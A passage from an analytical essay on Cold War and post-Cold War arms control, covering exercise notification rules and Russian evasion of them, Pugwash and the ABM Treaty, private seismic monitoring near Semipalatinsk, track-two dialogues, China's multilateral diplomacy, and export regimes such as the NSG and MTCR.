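Good compliance did not end the rivals' suspicion of each other. Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, finds that exercises remained a source of conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union, and sees little sign that either side came to see the other's intentions as harmless.

Hughes gives three explanations. Governments negotiated the rules competitively, each trying to expose the other's forces more than its own, so transparency stayed incomplete. A 1983 NATO policy paper, for example, listed reducing Eastern secrecy among its aims. The negotiators also failed to distinguish confidence, which concerns what a rival intends, from security, which concerns what it can do, so inspectors counted tanks and learned little about plans. Finally, the rules changed too slowly to keep up with technology that altered what counted as a nearby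 threat.

The second explanation fits the theory of cheap talk, since a government planning an attack can send the same notice as one planning a drill. Critics in the 1970s went further and worried that announcements might make the defender less alert. In *Memorandum submitted by Professor Beatrice Heuser*, Heuser told British MPs that the idea of building confidence by announcing exercises is largely Western, and that not everyone in NATO had always accepted it.

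Hughes (2021), in *Undermining a measure of confidence*, studied NATO's reactions to Soviet and Russian military exercises between 1980 and 2017 and found that the exercises' size and content seldom changed NATO's view of the threat. Apparent breaches of the notification rules did change it, because NATO officials took them as a sign that Moscow did not feel bound by any rules. This suggests that the notification regime did more to warn NATO of possible threats than to build trust.

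### The decay

Russia kept the rules fairly well in the 1990s, when compliance was easy because, as Hughes notes, it could not afford large exercises. Its treatment of the OSCE hardened after Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. Bond blames Russia above all, for obstructing the organisation's missions in Chechnya, Belarus and Georgia, but concedes that Western states had weakened their own case. NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 was hard to reconcile with the Helsinki principles, and Britain and Ireland kept the OSCE out of Northern Ireland while supporting its work further east.

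Russia used gaps in the Vienna Document's rules on exercises. Darilek had warned in 1998 that states could still stage large exercises as alerts, which did not have to be announced until they began. On 26 February 2014, as Russian soldiers were taking control of Crimea, Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. When Ukraine invited foreign military observers under the Vienna Document, armed men turned them back on the road into Crimea. In 2017 Russia and Belarus reported 12,700 troops for the exercise Zapad, 300 below the level that would have required them to admit observers. Western governments believed the real number was several times higher. Fred Tanner writes in the SHR Monitor that Western states accused Moscow of splitting large exercises into smaller ones to stay below the thresholds.

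OSCE members decide by consensus, so they could not close the loopholes without Russian agreement. According to a University of Glasgow project page, Moscow refused to update the Vienna Document while the sanctions imposed after 2014 remained. Russia did let the OSCE send unarmed monitors to Ukraine in 2014, but kept them out of Crimea and hindered them in the Russian-held east. The monitors left after the 2022 invasion, and the occupation authorities imprisoned some of their local staff.

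In the weeks before that invasion, Ukraine and its neighbours used the Vienna Document's procedure for questioning unusual military activity. Russia rejected requests for inspection and stayed away from meetings that the rules obliged it to attend. Other states still followed the rules. According to the University of Reading, Moscow received notice in January 2022 of Cold Response, an exercise in Norway that had been public since the previous June. Putin's government also went back to treating foreign criticism of its human rights record as interference, despite the "irrevocable" declaration of 1991. In January 2023 a Moscow court ordered the closure of the Moscow Helsinki Group, which dissidents had revived in 1989.

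Legal form made little visible difference to how long these rules lasted, since the binding agreements collapsed too. Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which set legal limits on tanks and artillery, in 2007 and left it in 2023. The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. The Vienna Document, which is not legally binding, was still in some use in early 2022.

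Moscow's compliance improved under Gorbachev, lasted while Russia was weak and on good terms with the West, and failed once there was an attack to prepare. That was the case that mattered most, since the rules were designed to make surprise attack harder. The decline is evidence against the idea that decades of meetings had persuaded Russian officials that openness served them, because the habit should then have survived a change of leader.

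Even then the rules could serve as a warning. Darilek argued that a government that refused an inspection to keep a secret would alert the defender by refusing. Suppose Ukraine's friends thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a Russian build-up meant war. If a government planning an attack refuses inspectors nine times in ten, and one with harmless plans refuses once in ten, a refusal raises the estimate to 69 per cent. But Russia had been turning away inspections for years. If a Russia with harmless plans would also have refused six times in ten, the same refusal raises the estimate only to 27 per cent. By February 2022, Western governments were relying on satellite pictures and intercepted communications, which had already led them to announce that an invasion was coming.

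## Dialogue among scientists and diplomats: Pugwash, test-ban monitoring and the ASEAN Regional Forum

Meetings of scientists usually create no duties like those in the Helsinki rules, which required governments to announce military exercises and, later, admit inspectors. Their organisers hope that participants will change their minds and then persuade their own governments, a process that researchers call transfer. In Clingendael's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, Dalia Dassa Kaye, an American specialist on the Middle East, separates three steps: participants start to think differently, adapt the new ideas to debates at home, and pass them to policymakers. Participants in unofficial dialogues also sometimes join the official ones later, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015).

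### Missile defence: from Pugwash to the 1972 treaty

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Canada, with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. Scientists from both blocs attended as individuals, and their agreements did not bind any government. A smaller Soviet–American Disarmament Study group grew out of these meetings. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the physicist Richard Garwin, who travelled to Moscow with the group, recalls that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty chaired it.

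By the early 1960s, many American strategists and physicists thought that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, would leave both superpowers less safe. The cheapest way to counter a defence is to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, so defences would speed up the arms race. They could also make a crisis more dangerous, because if both sides had them, each would have a reason to strike first. If a defence can stop 100 warheads, an opponent who strikes first with 1,000 still lands 900, but one with only 150 left after an attack lands 50.

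The legally binding ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the superpowers to two defended sites each, and in 1974 they cut this to one. The United States withdrew in 2002. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that the Pugwash scientists had carried the American reasoning to the Soviet leadership. Rani tested that argument step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*.

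American scientists worked out the idea at home before bringing it to the meetings. The best evidence is for the next step, persuading Soviet colleagues. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of that year. Two Americans who knew him before and after thought that informal meetings in between had caused the change. In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the physicist Frank von Hippel also named Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, as someone who took up the argument. Some Soviet scientists who never attended Pugwash reached the same view partly by reading American articles, but according to Rani, Evangelista suggests that they were unusually independent.

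It is much harder to show that these scientists changed their leaders' minds. They had access to the political leadership, which noticed when a scientist and a military official on the Soviet delegation disagreed about ABMs at a Pugwash conference in 1967. Soviet officials also sat in on a meeting of the study group that December. But historians have very little record of what the scientists told Leonid Brezhnev or his premier, Alexei Kosygin. In June 1967, three years after Millionshchikov apparently changed his mind, Kosygin still defended missile defence when he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made the case against it to him there, so Soviet leaders did not depend on their own scientists to hear it.

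Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms agreement, and their advisers may already have concluded that no ABM system would work well enough to matter, in which case Moscow lost little by signing. Rani considers it about equally likely that the advisers had all given up on the technology and that some still believed in it. Many American officials believed Moscow bargained because the US Senate had narrowly approved an American ABM system in 1969.

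A chain of plausible steps can still be improbable as a whole. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the meetings changed the Soviet scientists' minds, a 70 per cent chance that nothing else would have changed them, a 70 per cent chance that their advice reached the leaders in time, and a 50 per cent chance that the leaders would have refused a treaty without that advice. The chance that all four hold is then about 22 per cent. Rani treats the case as a big win for unofficial diplomacy. That seems generous, because the evidence is weakest for the steps on which the claim most depends. The scientists more likely made the decision easier for leaders who already leaned towards it.

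Pugwash's organisers have claimed influence beyond the ABM Treaty. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1987) took pride in having contributed "in some degree" to avoiding nuclear war, and listed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and both SALT agreements as well as the ABM Treaty. For most of these agreements, nobody has traced Pugwash's role in as much detail as Evangelista did for ABMs.

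The Dartmouth Conference has a similar reputation, with even less evidence to support it. Well-connected private citizens from the United States and the Soviet Union met under that name for three decades from 1960, and supporters credit them with contributing to several arms agreements. The clearest sign of influence on policy comes from a private visit that one founder, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, made to Nikita Khrushchev in April 1963. Test-ban talks had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his government to accept three because he understood from informal American contacts that three would be enough, and that Washington had then asked for more. Cousins helped to repair the misunderstanding by reporting the complaint to President Kennedy and urging him to make a conciliatory speech, which Kennedy did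 in June.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The quarrel over inspections had a technical cause. In 1958 British, American and Soviet scientists, meeting officially in Geneva, agreed on a network of stations to detect nuclear tests. When treaty talks opened that autumn, the American delegation presented new data suggesting that the network would have to be larger, and Soviet officials suspected bad faith. The 1963 treaty, which is binding, therefore banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground. American weapons laboratories kept arguing that seismometers outside the Soviet Union could not tell small underground tests from earthquakes.

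In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same, but it did not. The next month, at a physics meeting in Copenhagen, Evgeny Velikhov mentioned to von Hippel that Moscow might let outsiders set up monitoring stations. Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and knew Gorbachev personally.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wrote to Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev to propose private seismic stations in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry rejected the plan, and Cochran was ready to drop it until Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested trying the Academy instead. The Academy's delegates welcomed the idea at a meeting in Virginia in March 1986. In April, von Hippel accompanied a group of parliamentarians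 to see the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who replied politely but did not take the matter further. Von Hippel then took the group to Velikhov, who asked for their ideas, and Velikhov and von Hippel arranged a workshop in Moscow for the following month.

According to the Russian researchers Amramina and Pilipenko, Velikhov and the NRDC's Adrian DeWind signed an agreement on 28 May 1986 to set up three American stations around Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, and Soviet stations in the United States. The agreement was between a charity and an academy and had no force in international law. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that by mid-July American scientists had placed about a dozen seismic devices in the Kazakh hills. In October the partners agreed to link all six planned stations, the laboratories and their offices by computer, which the NRDC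 described as the first such network between the two countries.

The evidence for this chain is far better than for the ABM case, and includes letters, a signed agreement and newspaper reports from the same weeks. There is also a rough counterfactual, because the foreign ministry had refused the same proposal a few months before the Academy accepted it. A secretive government let foreigners record data about 100 kilometres from its principal test site. The scientists did not create this willingness, however, as Gorbachev had already publicly offered on-site inspections in January 1986 and wanted to show that his moratorium was serious. Velikhov and the Americans gave him a quick way to do so, and three months later he accepted military inspections in Stockholm.

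Von Hippel believes that the project had more political effect than the moratorium, because it showed, before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil. He took part in the project he is judging, but the US and Soviet governments did take a similar step in 1988, when each invited the other's scientists to measure a nuclear explosion at its test site.

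The project failed in its main aim of changing American testing policy. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, an aide to the Pentagon official Richard Perle, said their office had made verification its main public objection to a test ban because it was such a "showstopper", and that the NRDC was out to undermine that objection. The administration still wanted to test after the technical objection weakened. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests, but dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October, and the United States continued testing until 1992.

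In July 1989 the Soviet navy also let NRDC physicists put a radiation detector on a missile launcher aboard the cruiser *Slava*, to show that inspectors could count nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships. The detector easily picked up the uranium and plutonium inside, and a Soviet helicopter detected the warhead's neutrons from up to 70 metres away. The US Navy still opposed inspections of its ships. The two governments handled these missiles outside the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons, in politically binding declarations of how many they planned to deploy.

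Soviet policy changed more readily than American policy in several of these exchanges. Von Hippel credits discussions between the two countries' scientists with helping to persuade Moscow to suspend anti-satellite weapons tests in 1983. He also thinks a letter that he and three West European analysts wrote to Gorbachev probably contributed to the 1988 decision to remove 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. He concedes that Soviet scientists had a negligible direct effect on the American debate about missile defence. The Soviet government was probably easier to influence because a few scientists whom Gorbachev trusted could reach him directly, whereas in Washington anyone could make an argument and many people could block it. The scientists would have lost this influence if a different leader had stopped listening to them.

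### Dialogues that stayed in the room

From 1992 to 1995, Israel and a group of Arab states discussed arms control in an official working group. The group drew up non-binding steps such as advance notice of military exercises and a regional security centre in Jordan. Academics and retired officers held unofficial dialogues on the same subjects. The official group broke down because Egypt insisted on talking about Israel's nuclear weapons and Israel refused. The unofficial meetings continued for years but did not revive the official group.

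Kaye, in *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), compared these Middle Eastern dialogues with similar ones between Indians and Pakistanis, looking for changes in the participants, in society and in official policy. Participants in both regions often came to think about security in more co-operative terms, but their ideas got somewhat further in South Asia. Unofficial groups there had discussed advance warning of missile tests for years before India and Pakistan promised it in 1999. In the Middle East, Arab participants risked public criticism for meeting Israelis at all, and ideas from those meetings were hard to defend at home. More meetings would not have fixed this failure to spread ideas from participants to society.

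In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, Cuhadar (2009) drew the four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives mentioned earlier from the disputes over water and Jerusalem. Although water is largely a technical matter and Jerusalem is bound up with identity and religion, the initiatives helped the negotiating process in similar ways. The two sides have still never reached a final agreement on either subject. Çuhadar and Paffenholz (2020), in *Transfer 2.0*, later applied the concept of transfer to other ways of bringing outsiders into peace talks, such as national dialogue conferences. Inclusive Peace (2023), a Geneva research organisation, complained that it remained unclear how transfer to official negotiations works and called for a more evidence-based approach.

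Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar who has organised such dialogues, cautions in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015) against judging them only by whether a proposal soon becomes policy, because the right moment for an idea may be years away. The ABM case partly supports him. But if an organiser sets no time limit, a claim that a dialogue will eventually influence policy can't be disproved, so a funder could reasonably ask in advance which officials should adopt which idea, and by when.

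### What participants can and cannot report

Organisers usually evaluate a dialogue by asking the people who took part. Research on dialogue between groups also concentrates on participants, according to USIP. Organisers can show that a meeting changed participants' opinions if they ask the same questions before and after it, both of participants and of similar people who did not attend. Even that is difficult with so few people. If 12 of 20 delegates said that their trust in the other side had grown, and 6 of 20 people in the comparison group said the same, the 30-point gap would not quite be enough for ordinary statistical tests to rule out chance.

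A survey of participants cannot show that their advice influenced government. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010 and briefed every US administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's. He could truthfully have reported excellent access to decision makers in a questionnaire, yet in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) concludes that his assessments had little effect on American policy.

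Participants' accounts of failure are more credible than their accounts of success, because they have less reason to invent failure. In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton gathered the reflections of Israeli and Palestinian practitioners on what had and had not worked after the peace process collapsed. To show influence, though, researchers need evidence from people who did not take part in the dialogue, such as a memorandum in which an official adopts an argument from it, or an interview in which the official explains where the idea came from.

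### China in Geneva and in the ASEAN Regional Forum

In 1980 China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiate binding arms treaties. In 1994 it became a founding member of the ASEAN Regional Forum, whose statements are not binding. Chinese diplomats were new to such bodies and distrusted them, which made China a good case for studying whether taking part changes a government.

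Johnston, in *Social States*, studied China's part in both, and in talks on a nuclear test ban and on landmines, from 1980 to 2000. He looked for co-operation that could not be explained by material rewards, the threat of sanctions or a gain in relative power. He used interviews with Chinese and foreign diplomats, official texts and China's record of proposals to decide which of three processes best fitted each change.

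| Process | Where Johnston found it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicking: copying others in order to cope in an unfamiliar setting | Conference on Disarmament, 1980s | China built up a specialist delegation and adopted the body's routines, such as submitting working papers |
| Social influence: conforming to win respect or avoid embarrassment | Talks on the test ban and on landmines, mid-1990s | China dropped objections as it became isolated and accepted limits on its own weapons |
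| Persuasion: coming to believe the argument | ASEAN Regional Forum, from 1994 | Foreign ministry officials moved from suspicion to advocating multilateral security talks at home |

The first row is the weakest evidence of influence, since a country can learn a committee's habits without changing its policy. Johnston and Michael Swaine calculated in 1999 that in 1970 China belonged to 10 to 20 per cent of the arms control agreements open to it, and by 1996 to 85 to 90 per cent. But many of those agreements limited things that China had no plan to do.

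The test ban is the strongest evidence, because China accepted limits on its own weapons programme. Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. It is meant to be binding but has never entered into force, and China has signed but not ratified it. China dropped its demand that the treaty include a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and it compromised on the rules for inspections. It held its last announced test in July 1996, bringing its total to 45 or 46, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. Hecker considers the shortage of test data the greatest limitation on China's programme for maintaining its warheads. Johnston found no reward that would explain China's decision to sign. Chinese officials spoke instead about their country's image and the damage it would suffer if others blamed China for wrecking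 the treaty.

Hecker's account also contains the strongest evidence for the sceptics' view. China held about seven tests between 1992 and 1996, while the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped, and the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang concludes that these tests were instrumental in modernising its arsenal. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, then a senior figure in the weapons programme, told Hecker that China would certainly sign, but only after a few more tests. If he was right, Beijing had already decided in principle to sign before most of the bargaining in Geneva, and pressure there affected the terms and perhaps the date. China may still have decided early out of concern for its standing. It also made sure to finish the most useful work first, and American officials have since accused it of conducting very small tests.

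Johnston argues that members of the ASEAN Regional Forum could not outvote or punish China, so pressure explains less of its behaviour there and persuasion explains more. Chinese diplomats arrived worried that the United States would use the forum against them. By 1997 China was co-hosting a meeting on confidence-building measures with the Philippines and promoting a "new security concept" based on dialogue and mutual trust. Johnston attributes this change largely to a small group of officials who attended the meetings and then defended them to sceptical colleagues. Their arguments inside the ministry are better evidence of persuasion than public speeches, which officials may give only to please an audience.

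Critics usually reply that China gave up very little. The forum asked for voluntary steps such as publishing defence papers and inviting observers. In 1995 China got its partners to soften a long-term goal of "conflict resolution" to the "elaboration of approaches to conflicts", and it later resisted moving from confidence-building to actively preventing conflict. It also preferred to discuss its territorial claims in the South China Sea with one neighbour at a time. A government that wanted to calm its neighbours while it grew stronger would have behaved in much the same way.

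From 2013 China built artificial islands with military runways in the disputed waters. Johnston's study ends in 2000, so this does not refute his account of the 1990s, but a government that has been persuaded should keep behaving well when its circumstances change. The people who had changed their minds worked in the foreign ministry and did not control the navy. The Asan Forum's *ASEAN-led Multilateralism and Regional Order* makes the related criticism that drawing great powers into meetings run by smaller states does not help the great powers settle their differences with each other. The forum therefore seems to have changed how some Chinese officials thought and how China took part in diplomacy, but not what China did where it had most at stake.

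### American and Chinese nuclear scientists

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky chaired the US National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee, which had held useful private talks with Soviet scientists in the 1980s. He wanted a similar dialogue with China (Wang 2019, *Controlled Exchanges*). US and Chinese weapons laboratories had been in contact since the late 1970s. Their formal exchange programme began after a State Department official, Robert Einhorn, asked the Department of Energy in July 1994 to set it up (Prindle 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*). The programme was based on official approval and agreed projects rather than a treaty.

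That October, Hecker took a team to the Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang. Their hosts were friendly and talked openly, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, but they could not tell their visitors everything. The laboratory carried out a nuclear test in western China that same week, and Hecker did not know about it at the time.

On earlier visits, Americans had gathered information about the rock and the depth of China's test tunnels that later helped them estimate the size of its explosions, according to a 2026 history from AFSA, the American diplomats' association. Chinese specialists who trained at American laboratories later founded China's system for tracking its nuclear material. In June 1998 the two countries showed officials in Beijing a complete system for protecting such material.

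Politics in Washington ended the exchanges. In early 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, called the report's language inflammatory and some of its allegations poorly supported. A separate panel for the intelligence agencies found that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before cutting them off. Congress and government agencies discouraged contact anyway, and Beijing broke off relations with the American laboratories. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report published that September, lamented that the exchanges had ended when their benefits had only just begun.

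An attempt to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, wrote that his side was willing to resume. His Chinese counterpart, General Qian Shaojun, wanted the letter to say that the earlier co-operation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian would not give way, partly because many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and thought their own weapons scientists owed their success to theft.

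Co-operation survived with China's civilian institutes and changed practice there. Chinese colleagues at first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and changed their minds only after several visits and workshops. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, China and the United States improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. A shared centre for nuclear security training opened in 2016. China had its own reasons to protect its material, but it probably acted sooner and better with American help. It is less clear how much of this help reached the military sites, because the Americans lost direct contact there.

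The exchanges also had a drawback. Hecker thinks that Chinese scientists cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories organised research, and China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory on broadly American lines. He thinks China was capable enough to have advanced anyway, but an American official could fairly object that a rival had learned from the exchanges how to run a better weapons programme.

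Academics kept other channels open. Hecker, by then at Stanford University, ran workshops with Chinese weapons scientists until the early 2020s. Beijing severely restricted its participants' foreign travel after 2013, and the pandemic later interrupted the work. In 2020 Brad Roberts, of the Livermore laboratory, reviewed the US-Chinese Track 1.5 dialogues on nuclear weapons. He concluded that they had helped each side understand the other's doctrines and vocabulary but had not produced lasting policy changes or done much to reduce mistrust.

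## Non-binding rules for nuclear, missile, biological and cyber technologies

Governments that join export clubs or testing pauses agree to give something up, such as a customer, a test explosion or a class of warhead, whereas at scientists' meetings they only had to listen. Analysts can often count sales, tests or warheads before and after a promise, and these counts are better evidence of conduct than delegates' recollections.

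### Refusing nuclear customers

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, first published in 1978, are non-binding. Members promise to export listed nuclear items only if the buyer accepts international inspection of them and agrees not to use them in explosives. They also promise restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, the two ways to produce material for a bomb.

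At first the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines changed little. France gave up plans to sell plutonium plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but West Germany kept a deal with Brazil that included enrichment technology. American pressure better explains the Korean case, since that sale collapsed in 1976, two years before the guidelines appeared. The members then stopped meeting. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the international nuclear non-proliferation regime* (Poitevin and Tudosia, 2008), they resumed only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Iraq had bought much of its equipment from companies in member states, mostly goods with ordinary industrial uses that the guidelines did not cover.

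In 1992 the members added a list of such dual-use goods and a much stricter rule. States other than the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises could buy reactors and fuel only if they opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. This shut out India, Pakistan and Israel.

The guidelines contributed to a uranium shortage in India, which ran its power reactors at about half their capacity in 2008–09. Three years later, when it could import fuel again, they ran at nearly 80 per cent. Delays in opening Indian mines also caused part of the shortage, and American law had forbidden fuel sales to India since 1978, so the guidelines' main effect was on other suppliers. Those suppliers passed up a large market for 16 years even though no treaty required it.

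Two members avoided the rule by claiming exemptions. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to India's Tarapur reactors under an exception for safety emergencies, although almost every other member said the exception did not apply. China joined in 2004 and later agreed to build two more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an older contract covered them. The group also had no control over sellers outside it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member, made parts for Libya.

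In September 2008 the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 rule. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists the voluntary commitments India made in return. India would separate its civilian and military facilities, accept wider inspections, refrain from exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, and bring its export controls into line with the group's. It also reaffirmed its moratorium on nuclear tests. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, wrote that the group had succumbed to enormous pressure from President George W. Bush's administration. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had wanted trade to end automatically if India tested again, but the final text did not include that condition.

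India kept the promises that outsiders could check. It put 14 power reactors under inspection and conducted no nuclear tests for the next 17 years. But it kept eight other reactors closed to inspectors, and outside estimates of its arsenal rose from about 70 warheads to about 180. Critics had warned that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons.

In 2011, after seven years of debate, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on stricter conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Indian newspapers and opposition parties called this a reversal of the 2008 deal, according to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*.

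### Missile programmes that stopped and those that did not

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal association of 35 members with no treaty, according to NTI. The G7 states founded it in April 1987. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, and never to export factories for making them. The payload limit is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead.

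Supporters point to the programmes that governments gave up, but most of these cases have another plausible cause.

| Programme | What happened | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Condor II (Argentina, Egypt, Iraq) | The partners abandoned it around 1990 | American pressure, shortage of money, Iraq's defeat in war |
| Brazil | Kept a civilian space launcher, dropped military plans, joined in 1995 | End of military rule, wish for foreign technology |
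| South Africa | Ended its launcher programme, joined in 1995 | End of apartheid and of its nuclear arsenal |
| South Korea | Limited the range of its missiles until 2021 | A bilateral understanding with Washington from 1979 |
| Libya | Gave up its longer-range missiles after 2003 | Sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, North Korea | Went ahead | Strong rivals, and suppliers outside the regime |

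*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) argues that the spread of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction has been suppressed "to a remarkable degree". The Arms Control Association's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* adds that the surviving programmes slowed enough for neighbours to adjust, and that the restraint goes beyond technical barriers. A more sceptical Arms Control Association article calls the achievements "minimal at best" and concludes that even in the strongest cases the embargo was only a contributing factor. The Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a report for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff that found the regime had not achieved its core purpose.

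The sceptics are right that the table cannot show what caused each decision. But a regime of exporters should affect sales first, and the evidence for an effect on sales is better. In the early 1990s a Russian agency agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. Russia wanted the money and was not yet a member of the regime. After the United States imposed sanctions, Russia delivered the engines without the technology, and India did not put a satellite into orbit with its own engine of that type until 2014. The regime's list defined which sales were forbidden, and American law supplied the penalty. Without the penalty, Russia would probably have delivered the technology too.

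Members have also loosened rules that got in the way of business. In 2020 the United States decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of a less restricted class, after Gulf states had turned to Chinese suppliers. India had already tested a missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres when it became a member in 2016. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* treats India's inclusion as an important effort to control missile proliferation. Membership may well have improved India's export controls, but the regime could not limit India's own missiles.

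### Pauses in nuclear testing

Nuclear tests are the easiest of these acts to count. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each said they would stop testing while they negotiated a ban, but they signed no agreement to do so. The table shows how many tests each country carried out.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
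| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |

For almost three years no participant set off a detectable explosion, even though President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. The participants gave up little at first because all three had hurried through their planned tests beforehand. The United States carried out more than twice as many tests in 1958 as in 1957. During the pause, scientists at Los Alamos also carried out about 35 secret experiments, each of which released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive.

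On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began two days later. It carried out 59 tests in about ten weeks, so its engineers must have been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The pause in testing had not limited preparation, and the Americans, who had prepared less, resumed on a smaller scale.

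The pauses after 1990 lasted longer. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Countries carried out more than 40 tests a year on average in the 1980s, but 13 in total from 1993 to 1996, all Chinese or French. France suspended testing in 1992, but President Jacques Chirac resumed it in 1995 and carried out six tests amid protests and boycotts before he stopped for good. From 1997 to 2025 only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear explosions.

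This fall is far too large to be chance, but it cannot be credited to non-binding promises alone. The Cold War had ended, and the older nuclear powers had data from about 2,000 tests and were learning to check warheads with computers. The American pause was binding at home from 1992, when Congress cut off money for tests. After 1996 the test-ban treaty also mattered, because a state that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose even before it takes effect. The years 1990 to 1996 therefore give the clearest evidence about non-binding promises. In those years three governments kept their promises, one broke its promise and then returned to it, and one made no promise until it had finished its testing programme.

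### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991–92

The largest change came from promises that nobody could check. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons (some 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads) and remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar steps (Klotz, Koch and Miller 2011, *Unfinished Business*). He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to put naval weapons into central storage (Arms Control Association, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*). Boris Yeltsin extended the promises in January 1992.

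The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) classes the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-92 as politically binding and non-verifiable, and estimates that they led to the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 weapons. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large reduction in its history. The first START treaty had taken nine years to negotiate. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, recommend such initiatives when treaties are out of reach, because a president can launch them without the legislature's approval.

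Both governments already had reasons to get rid of these weapons. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July 1991, so American shells in western Germany could reach only friendly territory. A failed coup in Moscow that August made both governments worry about warheads scattered across a disintegrating Soviet Union. The US Navy was glad to be rid of weapons that took up space and complicated port visits. Rivals with these motives face an assurance problem, in which each is willing to disarm if it expects the other to disarm too. Some withdrawal would have happened anyway, but the exchange probably made it faster and more complete, because each side could tell its generals that the other was doing the same.

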